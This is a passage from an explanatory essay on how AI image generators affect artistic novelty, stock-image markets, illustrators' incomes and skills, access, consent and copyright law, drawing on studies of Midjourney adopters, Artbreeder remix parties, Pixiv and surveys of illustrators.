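Masterminds using AI contributed to the frontier month after month, probably because they made so many pictures rather than because each one was especially inventive. On average, they made 4.4 times as many as artists in the hive mind. Zhou and colleagues compare them with Picasso, whose importance also owed something to how much he produced. Artists in the hive mind mostly contributed only once. For example, if 5,000 artists each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a frontier work in a given month, about five such works will appear each month, usually by different people,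 and none of those artists is likely to make another soon.

Before generators, the top tenth of contributors among artists who later adopted AI accounted for nearly 35% of that group's frontier works. Midjourney's release made these contributions more concentrated at first. After Stable Diffusion 1.5, the top tenth's share fell to about 23% in the last six months of 2023. Among artists who never adopted AI, the top tenth accounted for more than 30% throughout.

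Generators therefore seem to have spread frontier works among more people. Popularity also became slightly more evenly spread in Zhou and Lee's earlier study, which measured it with the Gini coefficient. This is 0 if everyone gets the same number of favourites and 1 if one person gets them all. It was 0.794 for adopters, 0.807 for artists who never adopted and 0.824 for those who had not adopted yet. Only the gap between adopters and those who had not adopted yet is clearly larger than chance would produce.

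Some of the spread at the frontier may just reflect when people started using generators. Someone who first tried one in 2023 could not have made a frontier work with it in 2022, so the early months would look more concentrated even if all adopters were equally good at using generators. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that adoption dates may partly explain why the hive mind took longer to contribute.

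### What the frontier leaves out

The idea frontier is based on written descriptions of pictures, so it doesn't measure how they look. A photograph of a haystack and one of Monet's paintings of a haystack might both be described as "a haystack in a field", which would put them at the same point. Zhou and colleagues chose this method deliberately, to measure the artist's idea and leave out surface effects that depend on which model someone used. But an entirely new way of painting haystacks would not move the frontier, even though the earlier study found that the look of pictures narrowed most.

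A hull also doesn't measure value, so it can't be used to separate an inspired subject from a pointless one. A garbled picture might reach the frontier because the captioning network described it oddly. A work can also be important without being extreme. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Picasso's combination of Western and African art. It is one of the best-known breakthroughs in modern art, but it might not count by this measure, because it lies between two things that already existed and so might fall in the interior of the space.

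The compression to five dimensions adds some uncertainty. UMAP, the compression method, keeps similar pictures together better than it preserves the distances between very different ones, and the hull depends on the pictures that are furthest out.

Other checks were more reassuring. Zhou and colleagues built a second comparison group by mixing many non-adopters' idea spaces until the mixture resembled the adopters' space before Midjourney, and the main results were similar. Artists who used AI secretly would have been counted as non-adopters, making the two groups look more alike than they were. The findings held in a simulation in which 30% of the non-adopters were secret users, but the estimated effects shrank by about half, so the true effects may be larger than the reported ones. The researchers still call their evidence "suggestive of a causal relationship". They also note that the platform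 caters to hobbyists, who can post a lot of experimental work that a professional illustrator might never show a client.

### Remix parties on Artbreeder

Zhou and his co-authors treat artists as if they worked separately, but on Artbreeder, which Joel Simon launched for crossing and altering pictures, people work directly on one another's images. Since April 2024 the site has held daily "remix parties", each starting with a single picture. Users may remix anything entered so far by combining it with other images or adding a prompt. The instructions ask them to keep some aspect of the original and add a twist of their own.

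Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, collected 130,882 pictures from 368 of these parties. They used half of the parties to train a model of which kinds of picture are common on the site, then used it to score the novelty of 65,108 pictures by 780 people from the other half. A picture counts as novel if the model predicts few others near it in the embedding.

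Two of the three authors have a stake in Artbreeder. Simon founded and directs Morphogen, the company that develops the site, and Nusz, who exported the data, is also affiliated with it. They have made the original files public, so other researchers can check the analysis, and the results are not especially flattering to the site.

Novelty rose for the first six to nine hours of a party, then fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Later remixes also differed less from the pictures they were based on. The average distance fell from 0.45 for the first remixes of the starting picture to 0.30 for those at least 13 steps away from it. In 85% of parties, remixes in the last third stayed closer to their sources than those in the first third.

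The subjects also changed during a party, with the share of close-up portraits of women rising by 3.3 percentage points and armoured fantasy figures by 2.6, while landscapes and architecture fell by 5.1. Youngblood and colleagues describe this as a drift towards the site's dominant portrait style. The drift was modest, and the pictures became only slightly more concentrated in a few kinds. Pictures from Artbreeder's parties stayed much more varied than those from the machine-only chains that Hintze's team ran, but the parties were also far shorter, with half of their pictures no more than three steps from the start.

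In a May 2026 preprint of the study, Youngblood and colleagues wrote that pictures converged on common "attractors", such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture, and that users were less likely to remix novel pictures. After further analysis, they withdrew both claims in the October version. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, which Youngblood also led, came out between the two versions and still contains both claims.

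According to the final version, novel pictures got more likes but people did not remix them more. The effect on likes was small, about 4% more for each standard deviation of novelty, other things being equal. People remixed visually complicated pictures less, by about 7% for each standard deviation of complexity. Youngblood and colleagues compare this with hip-hop, where producers often sample a bare drum break because it is easy to build on. Artists looking for raw material may likewise prefer pictures that leave more room for changes than striking, finished ones do.

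Users' choices considerably affected the results. Remixes tended to be unusual when the source pictures or the prompts were unusual. Remixes that used more source pictures tended to be less novel, as one would expect if blending several images makes the result more ordinary.

Larger parties produced more novel pictures, although the effect was tiny and became uncertain when the researchers looked only at remixes with more than one source. Pictures from larger parties were also simpler. Youngblood and colleagues guess that people make quicker, plainer remixes when more entries are competing for attention.

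Everyone at these parties used AI, so there is no group of people remixing by hand to compare them with. The drift towards portraits could come from the generator, which may produce faces more easily, or from users who like making portraits and know that others like them. People also simplify pictures and stories when they pass them along without any machine. Youngblood and colleagues say they can't separate the generator's influence from the users', and the instruction to keep part of the original probably limited novelty as well. They also measured novelty relative to other pictures on Artbreeder. The least novel pictures there were polished fantasy portraits, and many of the most novel were things like mock magazine covers and cartoon interiors, which would be unremarkable elsewhere.

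### Averages, edges and attention

Much of the three studies' apparent disagreement about whether AI makes art more novel disappears when we consider the typical picture separately from the most unusual ones.

| Study | Comparison | Typical picture | Most unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Lee | Artists who had not adopted AI | Less novel in subject and look | Slightly more novel in subject, less novel in look |
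| Zhou and colleagues | Matched artists who never adopted AI | Less likely to be a frontier work | More frontier works in total, because of volume |
| Youngblood and colleagues | Earlier and later pictures in the same party | Less novel after the first hours | No separate measure |

If an artist goes from making 100 pictures, 5 of them unusual, to making 200, 8 of them unusual, their work becomes less original on average but includes more unusual pictures. Both of Zhou's studies fit this pattern for subject matter. For visual style, the evidence suggests that both the average picture and the most unusual ones became less original, though nobody has repeated that test with the newer generators.

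As the comparison column shows, two of the studies included artists who did not adopt a generator, so they give moderately good evidence that adopting one changed artists' work. Artbreeder's records show how pictures change when people and generators work together, but not what the same people would have done without AI.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (Wei, 2024) examined 15.2 million posts on Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site that has required users to label AI pictures since October 2022. Its platform-wide data capture the effects of new people brought in by generators, which the designs above miss. By May 2023, the number of new works each week had risen by more than 50%. A smaller set of themes also came to account for more of the art, as the Gini coefficient for tags, a measure of inequality, rose from 0.85 to 0.90 before falling back to 0.88.

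Almost all of that change came from works tagged with female characters, whose share rose from 41% to 53%. Without those works, the inequality of tags did not rise. Newcomers may have caused much of this without any change in the established artists' work. This is a simple before-and-after comparison of one site, so other changes on Pixiv could also have contributed.

Views and comments on Pixiv did not grow along with the number of works. If other platforms are similar, a few percent more frontier works will appear among a much larger number of ordinary ones, and the average picture will get less attention. People can only build on an unusual picture if they come across it. Artbreeder users did not build on unusual pictures more often, even when they gave them more likes.

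Machine discoveries can spread among people when people can see that they work. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes an experiment with a counterintuitive problem-solving strategy that only about 1 in 600 people found alone. When the researchers put three AI agents that used it into the first generation of players, people learned it and passed it on through four later generations without AI. As in Go, the players could judge the strategy by its results, whereas nobody can judge a strange picture that way.

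## Do generators add to artists' work or replace it?

Image generators can extend human creative work and replace it at the same time, because the people who gain new abilities are often not the people who lose work. This is an objection to the bounded-creativity argument, which is that generators extend creative work rather than replace it.

Suppose an illustrator needs £24,000 a year to keep illustrating for a living. She earns £18,000 from routine pictures for newsletters and packaging, and £10,000 from picture books that no generator could match. If her clients begin generating half of the routine pictures themselves, her income falls to £19,000 and she takes a job outside art. Her clients can now make pictures that they couldn't make before, but she also stops making picture books, which the generator can't replace.

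How common such losses are depends partly on how many generated pictures replace human work and how many are pictures nobody would otherwise have made.

### A marketplace that admitted AI images

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied one of the largest stock-image marketplaces, where businesses, bloggers and journalists buy ready-made pictures by subscription. In December 2022 the company announced that it would accept AI images if artists labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The company barred AI images from the market for pictures of real brands, such as Starbucks and Chanel.

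Goldberg and Lam treated 1,841 search terms, covering about 3.3 million images, as separate small markets. They compared changes in the markets that allowed AI with changes in the 395 branded markets that didn't. Samuel Goldberg presented newer estimates in a May 2026 talk, *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| Change after AI images arrived | 2025 paper | 2026 talk |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
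| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| Active artists making images without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

The percentages in the 2025 column are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. The paper's introduction gives smaller rises for images (78%) and sales (39%), apparently because those figures are the unconverted logarithms.

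These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI added and how much it replaced. On the 2026 estimates, for every 100 sales before the change, there were 182 afterward, 72 of images made without AI and 110 of AI images. Of those 110, 28 made up for lost sales of other images and 82 were additional. About a quarter of the AI sales therefore replaced human work, or 40% on the 2025 estimates. The true share may be higher, because some of the additional buyers may have come from other websites or stopped hiring photographers.

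Some artists left before many AI images had arrived. In the first six months after the announcement, non-AI production was already about 14% lower than expected from the comparison. Some artists who disappeared from the non-AI count may have switched to AI. The marketplace charges the same price for every image, so the study could not show whether AI would otherwise have pushed prices down.

Production without AI fell by about 17% in markets for pictures of people, compared with 23% elsewhere. The marketplace requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that photographers who work with real models can use this rule to set their work apart. Small markets for unusual subjects had the largest proportional growth in sales, but production in some of them shifted almost entirely to AI, so the buyers who gained most were often in the same markets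 as the artists most at risk.

The effect on variety is harder to judge. The 2025 paper measures how similar each new image is to the average of a market's older images, and treats the spread of those scores as variety. That spread rose by about 6% overall and fell by about 4% among images made without AI. But the spread can rise even if there are only two kinds of new image, with half near the old average and the rest in a tight cluster far from it.

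Goldberg's 2026 abstract reports that AI images are "heavily concentrated" in a small range of characteristics, which may limit their value to buyers, while artists working without AI moved into niches. In the sample of markets that the 2025 paper mapped, AI images mostly appeared in areas that older pictures had left empty, and then crowded those areas. Generators seem to have widened the range of images in this market but left most of the added range unfilled.

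### Artists who did not use AI

In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) report that fewer than 0.5% of established creators on Pixiv, the Japanese illustration site, took up AI. They studied what happened to the rest after NovelAI launched its anime image generator in October 2022.

Comic artists served as the comparison group because a comic needs its characters to look the same in every panel, which the generator could not do reliably. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of illustration posts and 4% of comic posts. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists' uploads, and by 14.3% among illustrators who linked to commercial pages such as paid subscriptions.

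Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, which matters to artists who turn viewers into paying subscribers. Uploads fell most among people who drew characters from the games and series that attracted the most AI pictures. This suggests that competition, not only dislike of AI, contributed to the decline. Still, an artist who uploads less to Pixiv may be drawing just as much and posting the work elsewhere.

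The illustrators most exposed to competition from AI also avoided tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of series, so competition led some artists to broaden their work. Comic artists may now have less protection from this competition, since newer generators such as Niji 8 can keep a character consistent from one picture to the next.

### Commissions and incomes

The UK's Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026, and 46% had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the survey, reports that more than half of the illustrators had earned less from illustration over the past 12 months, and 22% had lost more than half of that income. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the cost, more than half estimated £2,500 or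 more for the year, and nearly a quarter £10,000 or more.

The survey report warns against blaming AI alone, since the economy is weak and creative budgets have been shrinking for years. The question about lost work is also cumulative, so someone who lost a job to AI in 2024 can truthfully say so in every later survey. The share of respondents reporting lost work can therefore rise even if losses aren't speeding up.

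AI has also changed the jobs that remain. In the same survey, 62% had received AI images in a client's brief or mood board, and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comic artists were among those hired for this work. These jobs reverse the arrangement that the bounded-creativity argument describes, in which people direct and the generator carries out the work. The artist instead works from a picture that the client has largely settled using the generator.

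Other surveys have found mixed results. In PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), about 600 members of a UK photographers' association reported a 10% rise in income, although 58% had lost work to AI. According to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK and falling for part-timers. A profession can lose many of its less secure members while those who remain earn more, and surveys of current professionals miss the people who have left.

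The answers also depend heavily on who takes part. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals. Of these, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 54% said it had reduced their income. Envato, which sells stock material to designers, surveyed 1,033 creatives and found that 58% used AI every day, according to May (2026) in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*. Jiang and colleagues recruited mainly through artists' online networks and acknowledge that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to respond. A company's survey may attract people with the opposite views, but only one in four of Envato's respondents reported any financial benefit.

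National statistics avoid this problem but describe artists in less detail. Christos Makridis of Arizona State University used US data from 2017 to 2024, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT* (2026). In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, he reports that pay did not fall sharply in the artistic occupations most exposed to AI and that the effects on employment were unclear. But he measured exposure to language models, and an illustrator may be at much greater risk from an image generator than from a chatbot. His data also end before the recent British surveys.

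Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that US job postings for creative professionals rose over six months, and describes the change as redistribution rather than replacement. Adobe sells AI tools to those professionals, and job postings don't count freelance commissions, where many illustrators report losses. Strong evidence shows that generators have taken some commissions and stock sales from human artists, but it doesn't show a general collapse in artists' pay.

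### Will people still learn to draw?

Small jobs have traditionally given beginners practice with clients and a portfolio of published work. In *Is AI Killing Illustration?*, Hohnstadt expects AI to take these jobs first, because clients who want cheap event flyers and mascots will often accept an average picture. If he is right, the number of skilled illustrators could keep falling for years after the first losses, as experienced illustrators retire and fewer beginners replace them.

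There is little direct evidence that generators have made artists or art students less skilled. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues about younger artists giving up because they saw no future in art, but that is one person's impression. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to follow one group of students who learn with generators and another who learn without them, then have both groups draw unaided.

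An experiment in maths education shows why the way people use AI might matter. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 during practice sessions. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, but 17% worse than their classmates in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

A drawing student could use AI as Go professionals do, by trying an idea herself before checking it. For example, she could sketch a hand from imagination and then compare it with references. If she instead asks the AI for a finished hand and pastes it in, she misses what she would have learned by drawing it.

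### Who gains access?

Generators let people make pictures they could never have paid for. A village drama group can have a proper poster, and a father can illustrate a bedtime story about his daughter's rabbit. No artist loses a commission if the poster or story would otherwise have been plain text. The marketplace figures suggest that such additions are common even among pictures people pay for, and they are presumably more common among pictures people make for themselves.

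The gain is larger for a painter who can no longer hold a brush. Hiring an illustrator doesn't help if she can't afford one or wants the picture to be her own.

But disabled people also stand to lose. A quarter of the professionals surveyed by Jiang and colleagues described themselves as disabled, though the sample can't show what share of all artists is disabled. The researchers point out that art can be a more accessible career than salaried office work, so losing commissions may hit disabled artists especially hard. In the British illustrators' survey, 60% of those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others.

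A cheap subscription doesn't make using AI equally easy for everyone either. In *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, Foley (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of creatives used AI, and adoption was higher among those who could "afford to take the risk". Unlike an established designer, a freelancer behind on her rent may not be able to spend a week on a tool that turns out to be useless.

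Using AI may also damage an artist's reputation. One illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that "being caught with AI art is a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors would blacklist the artist. More than half of the people in Envato's survey didn't tell clients that they used AI. If only artists with secure careers can experiment openly, generators may widen the gap between them and less secure artists, even while giving amateurs new abilities.

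### Is making only a cost?

People who defend generators on grounds of access often assume that a person already has an idea and that making the picture is merely an obstacle. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) finds this assumption throughout media coverage of AI and art. The researchers searched Google and Bing for material published since 2020 and analysed 188 articles from outlets that regularly wrote about the subject, as well as 19 companies' product descriptions.

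The study found that the articles it examined favored automation over manual work, efficiency over exploration, the concept over its execution, the finished object over the process, and quickly learned skills over slow ones. Most of the views came from journalists and technology companies, and the artists who were included tended to give a different account. The study interprets a selected set of articles, so it doesn't measure public opinion or prove that coverage changed how people work.

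The bounded-creativity argument does identify a weakness in the claim that generators "democratise" creativity, since artists such as Matisse found some of their ideas by making pictures. The claim holds up better for people who already know what they want, such as the father with the rabbit story. He gets his picture without missing anything he would otherwise have learned, because he was never going to spend years learning to paint.

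### Consent and payment

In the British survey, 98% of illustrators said companies should get permission before training on copyrighted work. Many artists believe that training without consent wrongs them even if it helps other people make art. A publisher who prints a novel without paying its author may bring it to thousands of new readers, but the author still has a legitimate complaint. On this view, a larger creative space is a benefit to weigh in future decisions, but it doesn't cancel what AI companies owe artists.

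Defenders of training reply that nobody owns a style and that painters have always studied other people's pictures without asking, so a rule requiring permission to learn from a picture would put most artists in the wrong too. Critics answer that scale and purpose matter. A student who learns from an illustrator's work becomes, at most, one more competitor, while a company can sell images from a model trained on that work to millions of people.

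Much of the disagreement is about what artists agreed to when they put their work online. They accepted that people would look at it and perhaps learn from it. Those who posted before 2021 could hardly have agreed to its use in training image generators, because they had no reason to expect it.

Leaving one artist's work out of a large training set changes a typical generated picture little, a finding called attribution decay. This is a poor reason to dismiss that artist's claim, because it applies equally to every artist in the set, and the developers needed the collection as a whole. Attribution decay does make payment difficult, however. Suppose a developer shared £1 billion a year equally among five billion training images. Each image would earn 20p, and an illustrator with 500 of them would get £100, far less than the £2,500 or more that many illustrators say they lost.

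Payment for training and protection from competition are separate issues. Even if a developer trained a generator only on licensed pictures, clients could still use it instead of hiring illustrators. A hobbyist who has never sold a drawing loses no income when a company trains on her work, but she may reasonably object to the company using it without asking her.

Using artists' work without their consent may also lead them to share less, leaving less available to other artists as well as to developers. The photographers' association found that the number of publicly visible photographs on its members' websites fell by 46%, which it attributes mostly to fear of scraping. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that photographers upload less when their pictures go into AI training.

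### The law

As of December 2026, the law on training differs between countries and leaves much to the courts. US courts decide whether unlicensed copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much was copied and the effect on the original's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. One, Vince Chhabria, warned that training would often be unlawful where a model's output floods the market for the originals. Neither ruling concerned images or binds other courts, and Kim and colleagues still described the law as undecided in May 2026. Goldberg and Lam found that buyers substitute AI images for other images, which is relevant to market effect.

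In November 2025, the High Court in Britain largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It didn't decide whether training a model in Britain would be lawful, because Getty had dropped that claim. European Union law lets rights holders opt out of commercial data mining.

The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to count as the author of a generated picture. Copyright can still cover what a person adds, such as their own drawing or a creative arrangement of several images.

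### Harm that no single user causes

If many people use the same generator, their work may become more alike even though each person benefits from using it. Doshi and Hauser compare this pattern to a social dilemma. It is hard to say who has done anything wrong, because one more similar image makes no noticeable difference to the variety of art.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony, and Parfit concluded that each acts wrongly because of what they do together. The case for blame is much weaker for sameness in art. Viewers have no obvious right to varied pictures, and an ordinary poster for a drama group doesn't destroy any unusual picture, though it may make one a little harder to find.

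Developers have more responsibility than individual users, because one decision about preference tuning or hidden prompt rewriting can affect billions of pictures. Websites can also help by separating AI pictures from other work or limiting mass uploads, both of which Kim and colleagues suggest.

### Can wider access outweigh artists' losses?

Suppose a million people each get £5 worth of enjoyment from making pictures with a generator, while 500 illustrators each lose £5,000. The gains total £5 million and the losses £2.5 million, so someone who adds up gains and losses will favour the generator. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this method and asks whose individual complaint is strongest. An illustrator who can't pay her rent has a stronger complaint than someone who must do without a birthday card. The disabled painter's gain is harder to outweigh, because making art again may matter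 as much to her as a career does to someone else.

People don't usually think competition alone wrongs the people who lose to it. Photography ruined the painters of portrait miniatures, and few would now say its inventors should have kept it from the public. But those inventors didn't need a vast collection of miniatures to build the camera, whereas illustrators can complain that companies used their work to make the image generators that now compete with them. This complaint connects their loss of income to the dispute over consent.

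If the gains from image generators are larger than the losses, the people who gain could compensate artists and still be better off, so the benefits of access to generators are no argument against paying artists. Compensation alone wouldn't keep artists producing work, though, because an illustrator could accept the money and still stop making picture books. Paid apprenticeships and public commissions would do more to prevent that, because they pay people to keep learning and making pictures.
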